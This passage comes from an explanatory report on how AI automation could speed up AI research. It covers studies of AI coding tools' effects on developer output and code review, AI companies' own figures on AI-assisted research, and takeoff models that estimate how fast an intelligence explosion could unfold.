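Some discoveries help only once a company has trained a new model. Suppose each generation takes a year, with nine months of software research followed by three months of training. At 25 times the pace, the research would take 11 days, but a generation would still take almost three and a half months, so new models would arrive only 3.6 times as often. If the company also cut training to one month, they would arrive nearly nine times as often. In practice, research continues while a model trains.

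A company can shorten training by using better algorithms to train an equally capable model with less compute, instead of a more capable model with the same compute. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this would slow a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data accelerate AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. Without retraining, software efficiency might have to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which is used to halve the training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

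A simple simulation in the same research note gives a much longer delay. In one version, progress takes five months to reach infinity without retraining and 16 months with it. The simulation starts with a 100-day training run, whereas the 20% figure assumes companies have already shortened their runs as progress sped up. Starting with a 30-day run reduces the 16 months to 10. The delay therefore depends heavily on whether full automation comes suddenly or gradually.

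Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, although it doesn't expect runs longer than about nine months to be worthwhile. Companies chose those longer runs when research was moving at human speed, and would have more reason to shorten them if a model could be out of date before it finished training. They also wouldn't have to wait for a model to be retrained from scratch to benefit from better prompts, better tools or more efficient ways of running it.

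## What has AI work done to organisations' output so far?

AI tools have increased the amount of code that programmers write much more than the amount of software they release. A single project, such as the port of Bun, can go very fast, but an organisation has many steps between writing code and delivering something useful, and AI has sped up some of these steps more than others.

Software is a good place to study these steps because programmers' tools record most of them. A programmer saves work in sets of changes called commits. When some commits are ready, the programmer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review them and merge them into the main program. From time to time the team publishes a release, a numbered version that other people can install.

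### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who never did, using the second developer's activity from exactly a year earlier, when unrecorded use of the same tools was less likely.

The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and return a finished pull request. The table shows how much each generation raised output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

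| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3x |

With all three tools, commits rise by about 180% but releases by only 30%. The increase is much smaller after lines of code, which may be partly because AI writes wordier code, but that would not explain why releases grow so much less than commits.

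Demirer and colleagues calculated the combined gains by adding up separate estimates, and no group of developers showed those gains. The autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users theirs in 2025. The figure for releases excludes autonomous agents and covers only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adoption.

The averages also give a hobbyist as much weight as a professional. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active, and the lower figure is probably a better guide to a professional team. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check for this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, and who still made 23% more commits months later. Even if busy periods explain that entire increase, a bias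 of the same size would account for only about a fifth of the 109% increase with supervised agents.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

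Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the material it receives. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now describes how easily that material can replace human effort, not how easily labour can replace compute. In the best fit to the autocomplete data, θ is 0.75 and σ is 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows.

With these values, the formula predicts that 228% more code leads to 30% more commits and 9% more releases, close to the measured 36% and 10%. It also predicts that even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. This limit applies to a tool that only writes code. Supervised agents raised commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts from their extra code, which suggests that they also help with later stages. If future tools take over reviewing and releasing software too, releases could catch up. The fit is weak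 evidence, because the researchers chose two values to match five numbers and assumed that every stage works the same way.

### From releases to users

More software has reached the app stores, but people do not seem to use more of it. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps in Google's Android store rose from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 a month by mid-2026, after years of decline. New Chrome extensions rose from 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000.

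To measure use, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat for Apple and Android and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may have no time to find and try them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, including the code AI companies use in research. This in-house software doesn't need customers, so we can't infer much about its value from weak demand for new apps.

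### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's monthly merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit its staff's use of the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

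In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, 2.09 times as many. This increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the period. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, using other developers' output in the same months to account for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026.

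Even that is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two other methods compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI. They give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The developers do not seem to have reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers could not measure what the added code achieved, or tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or ones AI introduced.

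The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older projects, though the latter gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits METR's finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers, who were working on mature projects.

At one company, AI use grew far more than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose about 12-fold. Some of the money may have paid for better or larger changes, but anyone who judged the company's progress by its AI use would have greatly overestimated it.

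The two studies suggest different reasons why gains grow over time. He and colleagues found that output rose as each developer's total use of AI grew, but they could not separate this from the effect of better models. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch jumped once Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Gains did not grow among early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same. This suggests that better models are the main cause. If so, gains could rise again with each new model, without a long period of learning.

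### The shortage of reviewers

At He and colleagues' company, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The company coped mainly by having people review a smaller share of the code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

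These percentages understate the increase in unreviewed changes because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests earlier, there were 310 later, and the number without human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

Careful review also became slower. Before the rush, nine in ten of the pull requests that received written human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Once a person had begun reviewing, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge or close than others of similar size by the same developer.

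So far, the lighter review has not caused an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would show a sudden rise in broken code but could miss rare failures or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. The company was unusually favourable to AI, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit on what a typical firm would gain.

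Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. But weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both kinds of pull request.

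Changes get even less review in open-source projects, where outsiders can propose them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of a project's code had their AI-assisted changes merged faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### What the AI companies report about themselves

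OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Both companies chose what to measure and had an interest in the results, and outsiders cannot check most of the data.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

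In eight hours, an agent might do a week of a person's work or spend the whole time on a failed attempt, so running time is not a measure of human-equivalent labour. OpenAI also found that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure covers the six months to July, so the latest models may need less help. It does not show how long each intervention took, and an AI system judged which tasks had succeeded.

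Agents have removed some delays at OpenAI. Attendance has fallen at the sessions where several teams helped researchers with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher who runs them reached a record in August, but the company's supply of chips had also grown, so agents do not explain the whole increase. High-level planning still makes up a very small share of what agents write. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

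Anthropic's reports show a similar gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, that code per engineer had risen eightfold, and that human code review had become the bottleneck. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude led.

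Anthropic's estimate of the overall effect is much lower than its figures for code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company's August 2026 Risk Report described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. Amdahl's law makes this unsurprising. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did it instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about a third faster. Claude also helps with the other 74%, so the real gain could be larger.

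Staff estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was about fourfold. Even if that were accurate, the company would not necessarily progress four times as fast, because much of the extra output may be of little use or have to wait for someone else.

People are also poor at judging their own speed-up. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that in its own research people had struggled to answer such questions accurately. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. Without reliable measurements, people could therefore miss a large speed-up as easily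 as they could exaggerate a small one.

### Why agent hours can grow faster than progress

Cheap labour changes which tasks people think are worth doing. If a chart takes a person half a day, a researcher will ask for it only when it seems worth half a day's pay. If an agent can make one for two dollars, the researcher may ask for 20, most of them worth little more than two dollars. Every chart adds to the agent's hours, but the average value of an hour of its work falls.

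Some of the added work then waits in a queue. Suppose developers submit 200 changes a week and reviewers can handle only 120. The backlog grows by 80 a week, and after ten weeks a new change waits nearly seven weeks for review. The organisation can slow the developers down, review less carefully or let software do the reviewing. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly let software do it.

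The next table illustrates how these losses add up. It starts from OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, but the division into tasks is invented. It assumes that an agent-workday on important work is worth as much as a human workday on such work.

| Use of time | Workdays | Value in ordinary workdays |
|---|---|---|
| People doing research | 80 | 80 |
| People guiding agents and checking their work | 20 | 0 |
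| Agents doing important work | 90 | 90 |
| Agents doing minor extra tasks | 160 | 16 |
| Agents making failed or duplicate attempts | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 410 | 186 |

Without agents, the same people would have supplied 100 workdays of research. Total hours have risen 4.1-fold, but useful labour has risen less than twofold. Progress rises even less because the supply of chips for experiments has not grown. If progress grows with labour to the power 0.6, it rises by about 45%. That exponent best matched *AI 2027*'s estimate for faster researchers, but it may be too high here because much of the added labour comes from more copies rather than faster ones.

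More reliable agents could speed up a company's research even if their total hours stayed the same. If all 310 agent-workdays went into important work and nobody had to check it, useful labour would rise 4.1-fold and progress about 2.3-fold.

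## What do takeoff models predict, and how much depends on speed?

One of the earliest mathematical arguments for a very fast takeoff concerns speed alone. Suppose AI systems take over the research that makes computers faster, and each doubling of computer speed takes two years of the AI researchers' own time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AI researchers then run on computers twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one calendar year, and the two years after that in six months. The doubling times of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on add up to 4, so computer speed would grow without limit within four years.

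Ord traces this argument to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published a version in 1985. Yudkowsky put it forward again in 1996, and the philosopher David Chalmers discussed it in 2010 as the "speed explosion". Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The important question is how long progress would follow such a curve before something stopped it.

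### Where the speed explosion breaks down

The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In practice, each generation of faster chips has required more researchers and more money than the last. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the intervals are 2, 1.5, 1.1 years and so on, which add up to eight years instead of four. If each doubling takes twice as much work, every interval lasts two years and there is no explosion.

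The argument also holds only if every part of the work speeds up. Suppose six months of each doubling goes into building equipment, which takes just as long however fast the researchers think.

| Doubling | Months if all the work speeds up | Months if six of them never shrink |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 12 | 15 |
| Third | 6 | 10.5 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Tenth | 0.05 (about a day and a half) | 6 |
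| Total for ten | 48 | 96 |

With the fixed delay, the rate eventually levels off at one doubling every six months. That is four times the original rate and would still transform computing.

The argument still works if speed grows more slowly than doubling each generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose results Ord describes, found that speed can grow with the square of the number of generations. Adding a fixed amount of speed each generation is not enough, because the intervals are then 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

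The same limit explains Ord's finding that growth can accelerate towards infinity only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If rounds have a minimum length, only a limited number fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. In AI, a round can take seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for better training methods, and decades for a successor to today's chipmaking machines. The shortest rounds cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

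He thinks a takeoff might therefore have several phases. Progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once rounds cannot get any shorter, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate. Progress then levels off as AI approaches some limit. A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence of an approaching singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date.

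### A model with speed and copies

Later models mostly concern software. A company can use a better algorithm on the chips it already has, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture at scale. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this process, in which AI writes better AI software, the software feedback loop. A simple model of it is

growth rate of A = k × s × N^λ × A^(−β)

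where A is the efficiency of AI software, s is the speed of each copy, N is the number of copies, λ is the parallelisation exponent and k is a constant. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once software is four times as efficient, the same research effort produces only half the growth rate.

The formula adapts economist Charles Jones's model of innovation, which Ord and most of the forecasters below also use. They usually combine all research labour into one quantity, whereas this formula uses λ to discount extra copies but not extra speed.

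A one-time rise in s shortens the timetable without changing the shape of the growth curve. If every copy becomes ten times as fast, each stage takes a tenth of the time, but growth that was slowing down still slows down. Ord warns that this alone could be dangerous, because a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

The shape changes only if speed or numbers keep rising as software improves. Suppose a share f of each efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, makes copies faster and the rest pays for more copies. Then s grows as A^f and N grows as A^(1−f), and

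growth rate of A is proportional to A^(f + λ(1 − f) − β)

Growth accelerates if f + λ(1 − f) is greater than β.

Suppose λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5. If every gain goes into copies, f is 0 and the sum is 0.4, which is less than β, so each tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a fifth. If f is 0.3, a tenfold gain makes each copy twice as fast and provides five times as many copies. The sum is then 0.58, which is more than β, so each tenfold gain raises the growth rate by about a fifth. With these values of λ and β, growth accelerates whenever more than a sixth of the gains go into speed.

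The table shows how long efficiency would take to rise in each case if it started by tripling every year.

| | Everything into copies (f = 0) | Some into speed (f = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold gain | 9.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 1,000-fold gain, after a one-time tenfold speed-up | 11 months | 6 months |
| Million-fold gain | 27 years | 7.6 years |
| Million-fold gain, after a one-time tenfold speed-up | 2.7 years | 9 months |

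With the one-time speed-up, slowing progress reaches the million-fold gain sooner than accelerating progress does without it. A large enough initial speed-up could leave people very little time whether or not progress accelerates, though the debate about takeoff often centres on that question.

These figures leave out experiment compute, and including it could easily reverse the result. If progress scales with labour to the power 0.6, the exponent that matched *AI 2027*'s estimate for faster researchers, the 0.58 falls to 0.35 and growth slows even when some of the gains go into speed.

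There is little evidence on how companies would divide their gains. In Dean's projection for 2027, the number of copies doubles and their speed nearly doubles, which implies an f of about 0.5, although both increases come partly from new chips. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives Ryan Greenblatt's guess, in which much less goes into speed. A million-fold increase in effective compute (the quantity of computing combined with the efficiency of the software) might yield 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking only four times as fast but also considerably more capable.

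If software alone supplied that million-fold increase, the extra speed and copies would make research 63 times as productive at λ = 0.4. But at β = 0.5, ideas would have become 1,000 times harder to find. Growth would accelerate only if the copies' better thinking made research another 16 times as productive. On this guess, takeoff depends more on the quality of the copies' thinking than on their speed.

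### Returns to software research

Forecasters often use one number, the returns to software research (r), to summarise whether AI labour grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough extra AI labour for the next doubling, and progress accelerates. In the model above, r is 0.8 when every gain goes into more copies and 1.16 when f is 0.3.

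*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, collects estimates of r from several fields.

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, used by Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
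| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, so the historical record does not settle whether progress would accelerate.

The record may also be a poor guide to fast AI workers. Tadepalli measures research effort by the growth of AI companies' staff, so his estimate includes the full penalty for adding people in parallel. If λ is 0.4 and AI labour grows partly through speed, with f at 0.3, his estimate rises from 1.07 to about 1.55. A fixed supply of chips would lower the estimate, because companies' experiment compute grew along with their staff and the extra experiments produced part of the recorded progress.

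### How long takeoff would take

Three forecasts give speed very different roles: Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for *AI 2027* (April 2025), Forethought's forecast, and the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which the AI Futures Project published after producing *AI 2027*.

| | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Forethought | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff begins with | AI that can do all the coding in AI research | AI that can do all AI research | AI that can do all the coding in AI research |
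| Labour at the start | 30 agents per researcher, at 30 times human task speed | 30 copies per researcher, at 30 times human thinking speed | Enough to replace the coding staff, at no specified speed |
| Main source of later gains | Better research judgement | More AI labour | Better research judgement |
| Compute | No growth in training compute | Fixed | Growing |
| Result | Superintelligence after about a year (median) | About a 60% chance of more than three years of progress within one year | A 26% chance of superintelligence within a year and 43% within three |

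Older estimates implied a slower takeoff. According to a summary in the blog post *the ai explosion might never happen*, Davidson's 2023 report gave a median of 2.9 years for a takeoff in capabilities, from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform 100%, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

#### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, using the same chips. They then divided that time by a progress multiplier that rises during the step.

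| Step | Time with people alone | Progress multiplier | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at all cognitive tasks | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The whole sequence fits more than a century of human research into about a year. If superhuman coders arrived in March 2027, as in the scenario, the median date for superintelligence would be April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100.

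The increases beyond 25 come from quality, but speed still affects the later steps because it accounts for a factor of seven in the multiplier of 25. If the AI researchers worked at human speed and nothing else changed, the second step's multipliers would be about a seventh as large, and the step would take roughly two years instead of under four months.

Estimates of how long people alone would take are even less certain than the multipliers. To get the 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that ten years' worth of research would produce AI as good as a company's median researcher, and that five more would produce AI as good as its best. Going from 10 years to 15 is 0.6 doublings of cumulative research. They counted the next step as twice as large, so it needs 1.2 doublings, which raises the total from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19. If the earlier step had needed ten years instead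 of five, the same method would give 60 years instead of 19. For the last step, their 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

#### Forethought's simulations

In Forethought's model, speed matters mainly at the beginning. The 30 copies per researcher and their 30-fold speed help determine how much faster software improves when AI takes over the research. After that, AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, and the model does not distinguish faster copies from additional ones. The outcome depends on the initial speed-up, r, and how far software can improve before reaching fundamental limits.

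Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, from better software and more compute together. About half of that progress came from compute, which the simulations hold fixed, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress at its usual pace.

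Compressing three years of AI progress into one, about the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, requires an initial speed-up of more than three times, which Forethought considers likely. It also requires returns high enough to keep the pace from falling back too soon. Compressing ten years into one additionally requires that software can improve more than ten-billion-fold and that r stays high until software is close to its limit. Compressing thirty years into one would take either a gain of 30 orders of magnitude or a completely new approach to AI.

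Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers because several of the inputs are guesses. The most uncertain is the distance to the limits of software. The model also doesn't represent how AI would find the improvements, and instead extends past trends in how much effort each doubling of efficiency took. Progress could therefore be faster than the model predicts if there is a new approach, or slower if there is a dead end.

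#### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project gives speed a smaller role. Its researchers expect fast AI coders to run short of compute for experiments, after which further gains in coding matter less and less. They think the fastest takeoffs would come from better "research taste" (skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results). An AI researcher with better taste gets more from each experiment, so it can make progress without more chips.

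They ask whether improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of the progress multiplier faster than the one before. This allows a direct comparison with the speed explosion, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. The final column shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took six months.

| Case | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
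|---|---|---|
| Speed explosion | 0.5 | 12 months |
| *AI 2027*, with median inputs | about 0.7 | 19 months |
| Steady exponential growth | 1 | 5 years |
| *AI Futures Model*, with median inputs | 1.2 | 13 years |

Doublings get faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations, and 17% are at least as extreme as *AI 2027*. The full model gives faster takeoffs than the last row suggests because it also includes growing compute and further gains in coding.

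The probabilities of 26% and 43% come from the model with Lifland's inputs. He raised them to 30% and 60% to allow for what the model leaves out. AI might also speed up chip production and the wider economy, and companies with vast amounts of AI labour might turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

The new model also predicted a later start to takeoff. With median inputs, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, three to five years later than in *AI 2027*'s older model. About two years of the largest difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. The old model implicitly assumed that permanently doubling research speed would double software's growth rate forever, which is true only if ideas do not get harder to find. Including experiment compute added about another year.

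In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AI that could replace a company's human coders from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A later 2026 update from the project moved the dates slightly earlier again. These changes concern when takeoff begins and do not by themselves imply that it would be faster.

The predicted dates are also sensitive to modelling assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight inputs, compared with 33 in the *AI Futures Model*. It criticises the larger model for depending too much on the input that describes whether the length of task AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing that input could move the predicted arrival of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

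### Efficiency and capability

A company can try to get more AI labour for research by running its AI workers more efficiently or by enabling them to do more tasks. Tadepalli argues that neither is enough on its own. If AI gets more efficient but still cannot do some research tasks, people have to do them, and progress eventually depends on how fast those people work. If AI can do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the company spreads the same chips over more work and gains no extra AI labour.

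His model therefore has two separate returns, and both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating with fixed chips and staff. The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain that acceleration requires.

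The return on capability is much higher, at 3.45. To estimate it, Tadepalli combined the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. He estimates that each time the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Choosing a good research direction may take an expert an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of coding, so the estimate could be too high.

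Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and describe past AI development. The more dependable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

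The model treats one copy working at double speed as equal to two copies, and it leaves out experiment compute. Efficiency is so close to the threshold that either choice could decide the result.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI could already sustain an acceleration without any growth in staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- how much software efficiency rises when research effort rises
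- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much AI capability rises when software becomes more efficient

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

They estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the first quantity is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Tripling software efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that 7-point gain must triple research effort, so each point must make research about 15% more productive.

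Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, tripling software efficiency slightly less than doubles research effort. An outside boost to research still leads to further gains, but each is smaller than the last. An extra 10% of effort would lead to about 6% more, then 3%, and so on, for a total of about 24% including the original 10%.

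This is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration today, but not strong evidence. The loop seems to be getting stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will soon sustain itself. Their result also depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. They use an estimate of threefold a year, which covers only the main training stage, but cite another of tenfold a year for the whole process of developing a model. With the tenfold figure, the threshold falls from 15% per point to about 7%, and the present 9% would be enough to sustain the acceleration.

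Other errors could make the loop weaker than it looks. The 9% is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which people judge poorly. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year now that companies devote much more compute to AI researchers. If so, each unit of effort has achieved less than the calculation assumes.

Even a measured value above 1 would not show that acceleration would last. AI may be good at improving only some parts of AI development, and the other parts would then limit the gain, as Amdahl's law describes. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows until AI can improve the remaining parts. Ord likewise argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may change later.

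Progress could also accelerate in AI research without accelerating elsewhere. AI learns most easily from tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making an algorithm run faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. If better algorithms mainly improve the narrow capabilities, AI software could improve faster and faster while its effect on the rest of the economy grew much more slowly.

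## How far would the speed-up reach into science and industry?

A company can automate software research entirely on computers. Most of science and industry also involves physical processes, such as growing cells, running chemical reactions, operating machines and constructing buildings, which do not automatically speed up when the person or AI directing them works faster.

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 60 of them spent thinking and 40 on laboratory or construction work. If AI does the thinking 50 times as fast, the 60 weeks shrink to 1.2 and the project takes 41.2 weeks, a speedup of about 2.4 times. Even instant thinking would raise the speedup to only 2.5 times.

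Those 40 weeks of laboratory work could change, though, because fast thinking changes how the project should be run. Suppose the work consists of four ten-week experiments, one after another.

| Plan | Weeks of thinking | Weeks in the laboratory | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the thinking | 60 | 40 | 1x |
| AI thinks 50x as fast | 1.2 | 40 | 2.4x |
| It also merges the four experiments into two | 1.2 | 20 | 4.7x |
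| It also replaces one of those two with a simulation | 1.2 | 10 | 8.9x |
| The same plan, but with five times as much thinking | 6 | 10 | 6.3x |

Merging experiments takes more equipment. If each experiment compares three options, and the best one determines what to compare next, four experiments in a row need 12 tests. Merging them into two means testing all nine combinations of two choices in each, for a total of 18 tests. Merging all four into one would take 81.

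Simulating an experiment saves equipment as well as time, but only where researchers already know enough to simulate it accurately. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Drug researchers still need experiments for details it does not predict well, such as how other molecules attach to a protein.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

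Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asked how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. Amodei runs Anthropic and used to work in biology. He imagined millions of AI copies, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and named five things that would still hold them back:

- Cells, animals and hardware take their own time, and experiments often have to follow one another.
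- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out many shortcuts.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He expected the first four to loosen with time, as AI found better experimental methods or helped improve the rules. He guessed that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace.

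That guess depends on where biological progress comes from. Amodei thinks perhaps more than half of it comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new tools for measuring or changing living things. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to put it to use. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue many at once.

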